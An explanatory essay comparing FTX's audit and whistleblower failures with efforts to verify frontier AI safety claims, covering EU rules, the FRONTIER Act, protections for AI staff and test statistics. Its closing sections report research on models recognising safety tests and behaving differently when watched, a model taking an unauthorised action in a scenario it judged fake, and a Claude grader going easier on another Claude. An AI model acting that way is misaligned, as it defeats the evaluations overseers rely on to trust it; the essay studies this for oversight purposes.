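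A code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They also agree to have independent evaluators test those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Most of the leading Western developers have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

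The reports are self-attestation unless the AI Office tests what they contain, which it has had the power to do for four months. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator matters more than it might seem because so few people do this work. The Bahamas had a law and still didn't catch FTX, and a regulator with excellent powers on paper may have too few engineers to use them.

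### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside review of the largest American developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June.

The bill sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary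 on LessWrong, estimates that about five companies are in the top tier.

The annual audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. As Gallagher warned, that check alone would reward companies for writing easy rules. To address this, a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks under the bill, and the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough.

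Under the bill's odd definition of "good enough", however, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the verifier finds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. The bill would therefore allow more danger from more useful models, and the developer is likely to be the main source for the estimate of benefits.

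The verifier would have much better access than any American law provides today. It could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine the company's systems, including models that only employees use. It would have to describe any limits on that access in its report. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. These reporting rules are close to the expiring conclusions that Brundage and colleagues want.

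Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time. This would have made a difference at FTX US, where Armanino's warnings went only to the client. Under the U.S. House bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and most other violations would cost up to $1 million a day. A company at the $10 billion threshold spends about $9 million a day on AI, so the smaller fine would raise its costs somewhat but might not force it to change its behavior.

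The weakest part of the design is that developers would still choose their verifiers. The bill bans payment that depends on the result of the annual audit and requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but it does not assign them at random or pay them from a common fund. The under secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, a check similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. A verifier could lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be unsafe.

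However, people harmed in a disaster could hardly ever sue the verifier. They would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be safe from liability. Small verifiers may need some protection before they will take the work, but this protection goes much further than Prager Metis's indemnification clauses.

### A bill without a vote

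In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, was pushing for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's September record lists no step after the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced (*US HB9925*, 2026). Other AI bills got further, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

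OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI more likely supports the bill because it would replace several state laws with one federal law than because it would burden smaller rivals more, which is sometimes why large companies welcome regulation. The bill's hardest duties would fall on about five companies, presumably including OpenAI.

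*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft senators were working on in September would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Until Congress passes a law, the main federal arrangement is the accord that six companies signed that month, which no court can enforce.

### Secrets, staff and capture

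Developers object to compulsory review mainly because they want to protect their secrets. The Washington Examiner reported industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing in the June draft. Every outsider who can read a company's training methods is another person a spy could bribe or hack. The risk is real, but METR has already read such material at Anthropic, and developers let contractors and cloud suppliers handle sensitive data.

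The U.S. House bill protects developers' secrets partly by letting them restrict how annual auditors work. A company could make auditors read documents on its premises and limit note-taking or copying. Strict enough limits would make it hard to check the auditor's work afterwards. The SEC could show how little Prager Metis had done because the firm kept files, and an auditor that had to leave all the papers behind could not prove it had done better. The licensed verifiers, by contrast, must keep their supporting material for five years and give it to the government on request.

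The public would see less, because developers could redact trade secrets from the published reports and the government's copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Developers would have to explain each redaction, and a federal or state law officer who thought too much had been removed from a verifier's report could ask for a review. This would still improve on METR's position in November, when Anthropic alone decided what readers could see.

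A shortage of capable staff is probably a bigger obstacle. The new under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks and on licensing verifiers, and would then have to judge whether applicants understood systems that few people outside the companies understand. Developers would have until a year after the first licence was issued to hire a verifier. The deadline could easily fall eighteen months after the law passed, or later if nobody suitable applied, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

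The bill also lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a future model below the threshold could be as dangerous as one above it today. A regulator that noticed this would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

Compulsory review gives officials more power, which they could misuse. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary and could issue an emergency order without the under secretary's agreement. A secretary might spare a company close to the president, or suspend the model of a company that had criticised the president. The bill requires written reasons for an order, gives developers a hearing and lets them go to court, so an unjustified order would probably not last. It offers much less protection if the secretary fails to issue an order that is needed.

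The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents, which could have provided a second check. Trahan's office cites laws in California and New York, and a newer one in Illinois, as examples of such rules. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing.

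FTX's history offers some support to both sides. Japanese customers got their money back because Japan had its own strict rules and did not rely on the Bahamas to regulate FTX. But each supervisor saw only the company it supervised, and nobody was responsible for Alameda. A national regulator with access to a whole AI company would close that gap. Letting the states keep their laws until that regulator had shown it could do the job would be a sensible precaution against depending on a single inadequate regulator.

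## Would whistleblowers have exposed FTX, and can AI company staff speak out?

A regulator that can demand records still has to know which ones to ask for, and people inside a company can tell it. Several people inside FTX complained, including one who alleged that the group was mixing customers' funds. Nearly all of them complained to FTX itself, which settled with most of them and, as far as investigators could tell, never looked into their allegations. Staff at AI companies have more legal protection than FTX's staff did, but it covers few of them and leaves out many of their concerns.

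### Seven complaints and a disputed $25 million

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the complaints for the bankrupt estate, and Cleary summarised its findings. He referred to six of the complainants by number and named only the seventh.

| Who complained | What they alleged | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower-1, FTX US employee | Market manipulation and insider trading | $1.8 million settlement |
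| Whistleblower-2, lawyer at Alameda | Poor governance, and handling customers' funds without a licence | Fired, then a $2 million settlement |
| Whistleblower-3, FTX US compliance employee | Weak controls against money laundering | Fired after three months, then a settlement of about three years' salary |
| Whistleblower-4, FTX US executive | Misleading regulators and investors, and inadequate corporate structure | Resigned in September 2022 with a deal that Cleary valued at over $16 million |
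| Whistleblower-5 | Mixing of customers' funds, poor separation between companies, market manipulation and breaches of CFTC rules | Fired, then a settlement after the bankruptcy |
| Whistleblower-6 | Market manipulation and a concealed relationship with Alameda | Offered $200,000, but no settlement before the bankruptcy |
| Pavel Pogodin, outside lawyer | Money laundering, unlicensed money transmission and market manipulation, in a 2019 lawsuit | Over $3 million, partly to hire him as FTX's lawyer |

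The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024) counted six whistleblowers, while DL News' *FTX paid $25m to whistleblowers before bankruptcy* counted seven. Seven is Cleary's figure, but it is correct only if it includes Pogodin, who had not worked at FTX before he sued it. There may have been more, because FTX kept no record of complaints. Quinn Emanuel had to find them by reading severance agreements, which would miss anyone who complained and left without signing one.

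Cleary said the settlements totalled more than $25 million, but FTX probably never paid much of that in cash. Brett Harrison, the former head of FTX US, recognised his concerns in the description of Whistleblower-4 and replied, "I was not paid $16M". He said that he had kept some of his shares when he left, and that they became worthless before he was allowed to sell them. Without his deal, the total falls to around $9 million. Whistleblower-5 settled after the bankruptcy and Whistleblower-6 had only an offer, so FTX had not settled with all seven before the bankruptcy, although the DL News headline suggests it had.

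The smaller payments were still generous. Whistleblower-1 received nine times a year's salary after working at FTX US for less than two months. FTX then hired Whistleblower-1's lawyers for five years at more than $200,000 a month, a contract worth over $12 million. Before the bankruptcy, they produced only a three-page memorandum, written by a non-lawyer. Quinn Emanuel also found no evidence that Pogodin did any legal work for FTX. Whatever FTX intended, a lawyer it had hired could hardly represent the next employee with a complaint.

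Whistleblower-4 set out his concerns in a letter to Bankman-Fried, Singh and Daniel Friedberg, a senior in-house lawyer. Friedberg told him he should not have written it and suggested he apologise to Bankman-Fried. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Friedberg handled most of the settlements, with help from two other in-house lawyers and Bankman-Fried's father. The estate sued Friedberg over this and much else, and the case was still pending when Cleary reported in May 2024.

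### Which complaints pointed to the missing money?

Whistleblower-5 came closest, by correctly alleging that FTX was mixing customers' funds. The estate's lawyers later determined that FTX had fired this person for inappropriate conduct, which might have made a regulator more cautious about the complaint.

Whistleblower-2's complaint was nearly as useful, although it sounds like a paperwork issue. A trading firm needs a licence to transmit money only if it handles other people's money, so anyone who followed up the complaint would have had to ask why customers' dollars were going to Alameda. Prager Metis failed to ask that question when it saw the wiring instructions.

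The other complaints had less to do with the theft. Harrison said he had complained about "deep organizational dysfunction", not crime. Nothing in Cleary's summary suggests that any of the seven knew billions of dollars were missing.

Other employees knew important facts without knowing what they meant. DL News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in May 2022 the chief economist of LedgerX told his boss that FTX's code gave Alameda special treatment in a few places. His boss replied that the offshore exchange had looser rules, but agreed that the code needed cleaning up. Later that year two senior FTX lawyers, Ryne Miller and Can Sun, learned that Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Miller knew Alameda was spending customers' money. Sun testified that he learned only on 7 November, the day before withdrawals stopped, that the exemption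 allowed Alameda to do so.

A protected route to a regulator already existed in part, because the SEC and the CFTC both accept anonymous tips and pay for good ones. LedgerX's staff worked for a company that reported to the CFTC every month, so they would have known where to report concerns. There is no public record of whether any of the seven contacted either agency.

A tip from Whistleblower-2 or Whistleblower-5 would have given an official good reason to ask for Alameda's bank statements, which would have shown customers' deposits arriving. Salame's disclosure led the Bahamian regulator to freeze assets within a day, so a tip from someone who knew enough could bring quick action. But Salame spoke only when the exchange was already failing, and most of the people who knew as much as he did were committing the fraud. A protected way to report would probably have helped with two of the seven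 complaints, if the official receiving them had authority over Alameda and the patience to pursue a vague allegation.

The leaked balance sheet did more damage than all seven complaints put together because it reached people who could withdraw their money.

### How often insiders uncover fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with 17% of the detections and the media and industry regulators with about 13% each. Auditors and the SEC, which have a formal duty to catch fraud, were credited with fewer, at 10% and 7%.

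The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a similar result in a different sample. For its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, it collected 1,921 cases from fraud examiners around the world. Tips exposed 43% of them, and just over half of those tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed about 22% of all the cases. External auditors exposed 3%.

Most of the association's cases concern employees who stole from their employers. Bosses usually welcome tips about such theft, but FTX's employees would have been reporting the fraud to the man who ran it. Both studies also count only frauds that somebody eventually found, so they can't show how often employees knew and kept quiet.

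Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud on the American government can receive part of the money it recovers. The law covers much of health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, but a gap this large suggests that the reward matters.

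People need some incentive to speak up, because doing so is often ruinous. Of the employees the study could identify by name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

### What American securities law offers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a similar reward for people who report breaches of securities law. If an informant volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects. Informants can stay anonymous if they use a lawyer. Companies may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop anyone from talking to the SEC.

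The Act also lets an employee sue for double back pay after retaliation, but only if the employee had reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that complaining to one's own company is not enough. Most of FTX's complainants seem to have gone only to FTX, so they would have had no claim under this rule.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who complain internally about fraud on shareholders, but it covers listed companies and their contractors, and FTX was private. An FTX employee in 2022 therefore had to choose between a settlement within weeks and an uncertain award several years later. That award would also depend on the SEC collecting money from a company that might be bankrupt by then.

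Even with a tip line, a regulator has to sort through many other reports to find a fraud like FTX's. The SEC received almost 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

For AI staff, the main difficulty is that securities law doesn't cover every serious safety concern. If a developer tells investors that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, an employee who knows the company skipped the test can report a false statement that investors might have relied on. A colleague who thinks the company ran the test honestly but made it far too easy to pass has nothing to report under that law, even though this concern could easily be the more important one.

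### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to discourage departing employees from voicing either kind of concern. Vox reported in May 2024 that they risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also prohibited them from mentioning that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

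Within days of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. But the threat alone would have kept most people quiet, and Kokotajlo had to risk most of what he owned without knowing whether OpenAI would carry it out.

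That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies "not to retaliate" against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

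Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group behind the letter accused the company of recklessness but offered little detail, and said that confidentiality agreements were the reason. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the letter whether the agreements were hiding anything serious.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, which they said could stop staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

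### Who can speak now, and to whom?

Lawmakers have since written protections specifically for AI. The table compares them with the older securities laws.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud and breaches of securities rules | Supervisors, federal agencies or Congress |
| Dodd-Frank | Employees who tell the SEC | Breaches of securities law | The SEC |
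| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for handling serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, regulators and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Staff of AI companies | Substantial dangers, as well as breaches of law | The company or the government |

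California's law covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of a serious safety incident. A data-centre engineer who discovers that thieves could copy a model's weights might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that SB 53 also limits its protection of safety warnings to risks that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face hack might well have fallen short of that. However, an eligible employee who knows that a system card is misleading about catastrophic risk can report that to the attorney general as a breach of SB 53. Other employees could try to use California's general law protecting people who report illegal conduct. Large developers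 must also give eligible staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them on the response.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office accepts anonymous tips online. The directive also protects people who go public if regulators have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason. These protections are stronger than anything in American law, but most frontier developers' staff work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could send a tip to Brussels but probably couldn't use the directive to get a job back.

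Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further than California's law. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. Neither version had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

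They support the bill but consider it incomplete. To explain why it is needed, they imagine an OpenAI employee who foresees the Hugging Face hack and warns a government agency. It's unclear whether any existing law would protect that person, because federal protections for private-sector employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. That gap matters more now that the press has reported that OpenAI staff raised security concerns before the hack, though apparently inside the company.

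### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. This account comes from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

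OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the hack. It has not said publicly what any of the three did.

Each researcher described a different conversation. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they never did. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

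In a joint letter on 8 October, the dismissed researchers denied leaking to the news site The Information, which had reported concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside assessors less access.

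The timing fits both accounts. METR published its report on the hack in late August, and the article about Astra appeared on 1 September. A company might have acted a few weeks later either to punish people for being too open with METR or because it was looking for a leak. OpenAI had invited METR in, which counts somewhat against the idea that it wanted no scrutiny, and it may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. But its statement is self-attestation, and without the evidence, an outsider has no sound basis for choosing between the two accounts.

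SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is entirely correct. As a safety researcher, he was probably the type of employee the law covers. But the law covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and it has no category for a private outside assessor invited by the company, such as METR.

This is a serious gap, because assessors such as METR depend on staff being candid. An employee who isn't sure which answers could get them fired will say less. A developer could fix much of this by stating in writing what staff may tell an assessor, promising not to punish them for staying within those limits, and letting someone independent review any dismissal that follows.

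Such disputes are hard to settle. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. Whether or not she is right, her former colleagues saw her lose her job after she objected.

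### What an insider can and can't establish

FTX's lawyers knew about Alameda's exemption but missed its purpose. An employee of an AI company can make the opposite mistake, for example by treating a bad test result as a current danger without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem. Because the work is divided among many people, even an honest, expert employee may be wrong about what the company as a whole is doing.

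Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, a concern about the technology rather than the company's conduct. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher's public warning that month. The speaker of New York's city council then asked Coxon to testify in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His former job is a good reason to listen to him, but his warning is largely a forecast, and many people who have done similar work would disagree with it. No single document could prove him right, whereas a bank statement would have confirmed what Whistleblower-5 said.

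AI staff may also hold information that nobody should publish, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards against weapons questions, or the details of how a company protects its weights. Developers need to be able to fire someone who posts that online. The usual compromise is to protect disclosures to a few named authorities but not public ones. This works only if the authority has people who can understand the material and keep it secret. The California attorney general's office presumably has few experts on model training.

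Insiders can still be useful, because a regulator can investigate a tip without having to believe it. An employee who says "ask for the September test results" gives an official something to check, and if the complaint is mistaken, the results will usually show it.

### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press, which gave its staff the Sarbanes-Oxley protection that employees of Google and Meta already had. An Anthropic employee who reasonably believes that the company is deceiving shareholders now has a legal claim if Anthropic retaliates against them for telling a manager. The employee has only 180 days to file the claim, but the company can't force it into private arbitration. Staff could already report to the SEC before the listing, because private companies can defraud investors too.

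The listing also puts safety claims in front of public investors. If Anthropic falsely told shareholders that it had completed a safety test, and the test mattered to the value of the business, an employee could report the statement as possible securities fraud. A statement such as "we believe the risk is low" is harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A lawyer might now look more closely at the difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research, though that difference would not necessarily break the law.

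Employees can sell listed shares more easily than shares in a private company, so once any restrictions on sales have ended, they have less to fear from an employer who controls what their shares are worth. But until they sell, a warning that frightens investors will make them and most of their colleagues poorer. An employee who thinks Anthropic's risk reports are sincere but wrong still has little to take to the SEC and would have to rely mainly on SB 53.

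## Why is a safety claim harder to verify than a bank balance?

FTX either had its customers' money on a given day or didn't. Accountants have accepted rules for counting what an exchange owes and holds, and outside banks had records of the dollars.

"The risk of catastrophe from our models is low" is a forecast about an event that has never happened. No outside institution keeps a record of that risk, and the industry has no agreed standard for "low". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The change may be sensible, but outsiders have nothing they can count to confirm it.

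Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either, because one uneventful year barely distinguishes a low risk from a high one. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, a year will pass without one 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 20, fifty times higher, a year will still pass without one 95% of the time.

Auditors also have to assess forecasts, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad next year. They can't confirm that number with anyone, so they examine the bank's method and may make a separate estimate. Because loans go bad every year, they can also compare old forecasts with what happened, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

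### From "we ran the test" to "the model is safe"

Many of the claims developers make are much easier to check than a forecast.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| We ran this test on this model | Read the logs or run the test again | Whether it was a good test |
| Our model weights are secured to this standard | Look for each measure in the standard and try to break in | Whether a better thief would succeed |
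| This safeguard blocks requests of this kind | Send such requests and check where the safeguard is switched on | Requests nobody thought of, and places nobody looked |
| This model is safe | Check the evidence and reasoning behind the claim | Most of what matters |

The safety claims most like a bank balance are those about tests that have already happened, because they can be checked against records. METR, for example, could correct Anthropic's account of its staff survey by comparing it with the form and the answers.

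Security is harder to verify because thieves try to defeat it. If a security standard requires two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, an auditor can check whether the system enforces that rule. The auditor can also hire hackers to attempt a theft, but their failure wouldn't show that other hackers would fail.

Anyone can ask a chatbot for help with a weapon and see whether it refuses, but this tests the safeguards only on the route that person used to reach the model. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, notes that the company had not noticed the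 gap earlier. A member of the public who tested the filters in December 2025 could have found them working and wrongly concluded that they were working everywhere. To find the gap, someone needed a list of all the ways people could reach the model, just as FTX's auditors needed a list of all the accounts that received customers' money.

"This model is safe" depends on all of these claims and also on how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried.

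### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose an assessor sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests, chosen at random from the kind that real users send, and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

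The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most about 3 times in 1,000. In general, dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate.

If the model receives a million such requests a day, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 means 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 3,000. To rule out more than one failure a day, the assessor would need to run about three million tests without a failure, and for some kinds of failure even one a day would be far too many.

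This calculation also makes generous assumptions. The tests have to be independent, but a thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single test. They have to resemble real use, but a determined criminal doesn't choose requests at random. The assessor has to notice every failure, and the developer has to not change the model or its filters afterwards.

The model also has to behave the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose it recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests as tests and behaves better in those than it would in real use. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound rises to about 3 in 100, or 30,000 failures a day. If the model recognises all 1,000, the tests give no bound. To correct for this, an assessor needs to know how many tests the model recognised and how that changed its behaviour.

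### Can models recognise a test?

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and the simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. Each model's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

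The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, so today's scores may well be higher. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and others, which used 1,000 transcripts. The best score on that benchmark was 0.83, or 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The two sets of transcripts differ too much to compare the scores directly.

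These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers prompted them to consider the question. They could understate it if a model answered dishonestly, which nobody has ruled out. Some of the apparent skill may also come from recognising a writing style. Every judging model tended to rate real conversations written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when ideally it would have explained none.

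Britain's AI Security Institute had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no sabotage by any of them. It also looked at whether the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it reasoned step by step first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

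The lower figures for Opus aren't necessarily good news, because a model may register that it's in a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose weights are public. In every one they found a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary chats, with a score above 0.7 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. They then gave each model 1,000 questions from an honesty test, three times each. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

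The strength of the internal pattern on a question also barely predicted whether the answer would mention testing. Heidari and colleagues told the AI grader to choose the lower category when in doubt, so it may have missed some hints. Even so, an assessor who reads only what a model writes probably misses most of its evaluation awareness.

### Does it change what they do?

A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

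In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams created a harmless version of the problem by training coding models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning. It still used type hints 7.0% more in tests, and in a smaller second model the gap was 65.3%. The experiment shows that a model can stop mentioning tests and still treat them differently. It doesn't show that ordinary models have this habit, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

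The evidence is patchier for models that nobody has trained in this way. Neo Research placed Chinese models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that, by Neo Research's measure, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its response 60% of the time, compared with 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, which suggests that the problem will grow as models improve.

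In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models did, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. By November it reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), who reports these numbers in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, finds the company's wording confusing and objects that it doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

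That complaint is fair because an assessor would need those facts to correct a failure rate. A model that refuses a dangerous request because it detects a test is much more worrying than one that changes its tone.

### How developers allow for it

One approach is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues rebuilt their simulated workplace to imitate a real coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, models could then hardly tell the imitation from the institute's real records. The best model picked out the test 62% of the time, and most did worse than a coin flip. But all the models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, since AI is often not yet used in the most dangerous situations. Anthropic also concedes that simulated deployments "are never perfect replicas of real ones".

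OpenAI researchers have suggested taking a real user's conversation and having the new model rewrite the last reply. This gives a natural setting, but the rest of the conversation keeps the older model's style. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages, the original writer's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic uses a tool that translates this activity into English, and has a Claude model search the translations for anything that doesn't match what the tested model wrote. In one long simulation, Mythos 5.1 gave sound advice to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases, the model seemed to regard a scenario as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic did not consider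 any of these cases a sign of serious misalignment.

This is better evidence than the model's own words, though it has weaknesses. Anthropic analysed an early version of Mythos 5.1, mostly using transcripts that its monitors had already flagged. The investigation may also be slightly less independent because Claude was investigating Claude. When Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour, it was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 if told that another Claude was responsible. Anthropic's staff reviewed the findings, but the company admits that "a sufficiently clever model" might fool its assessments.

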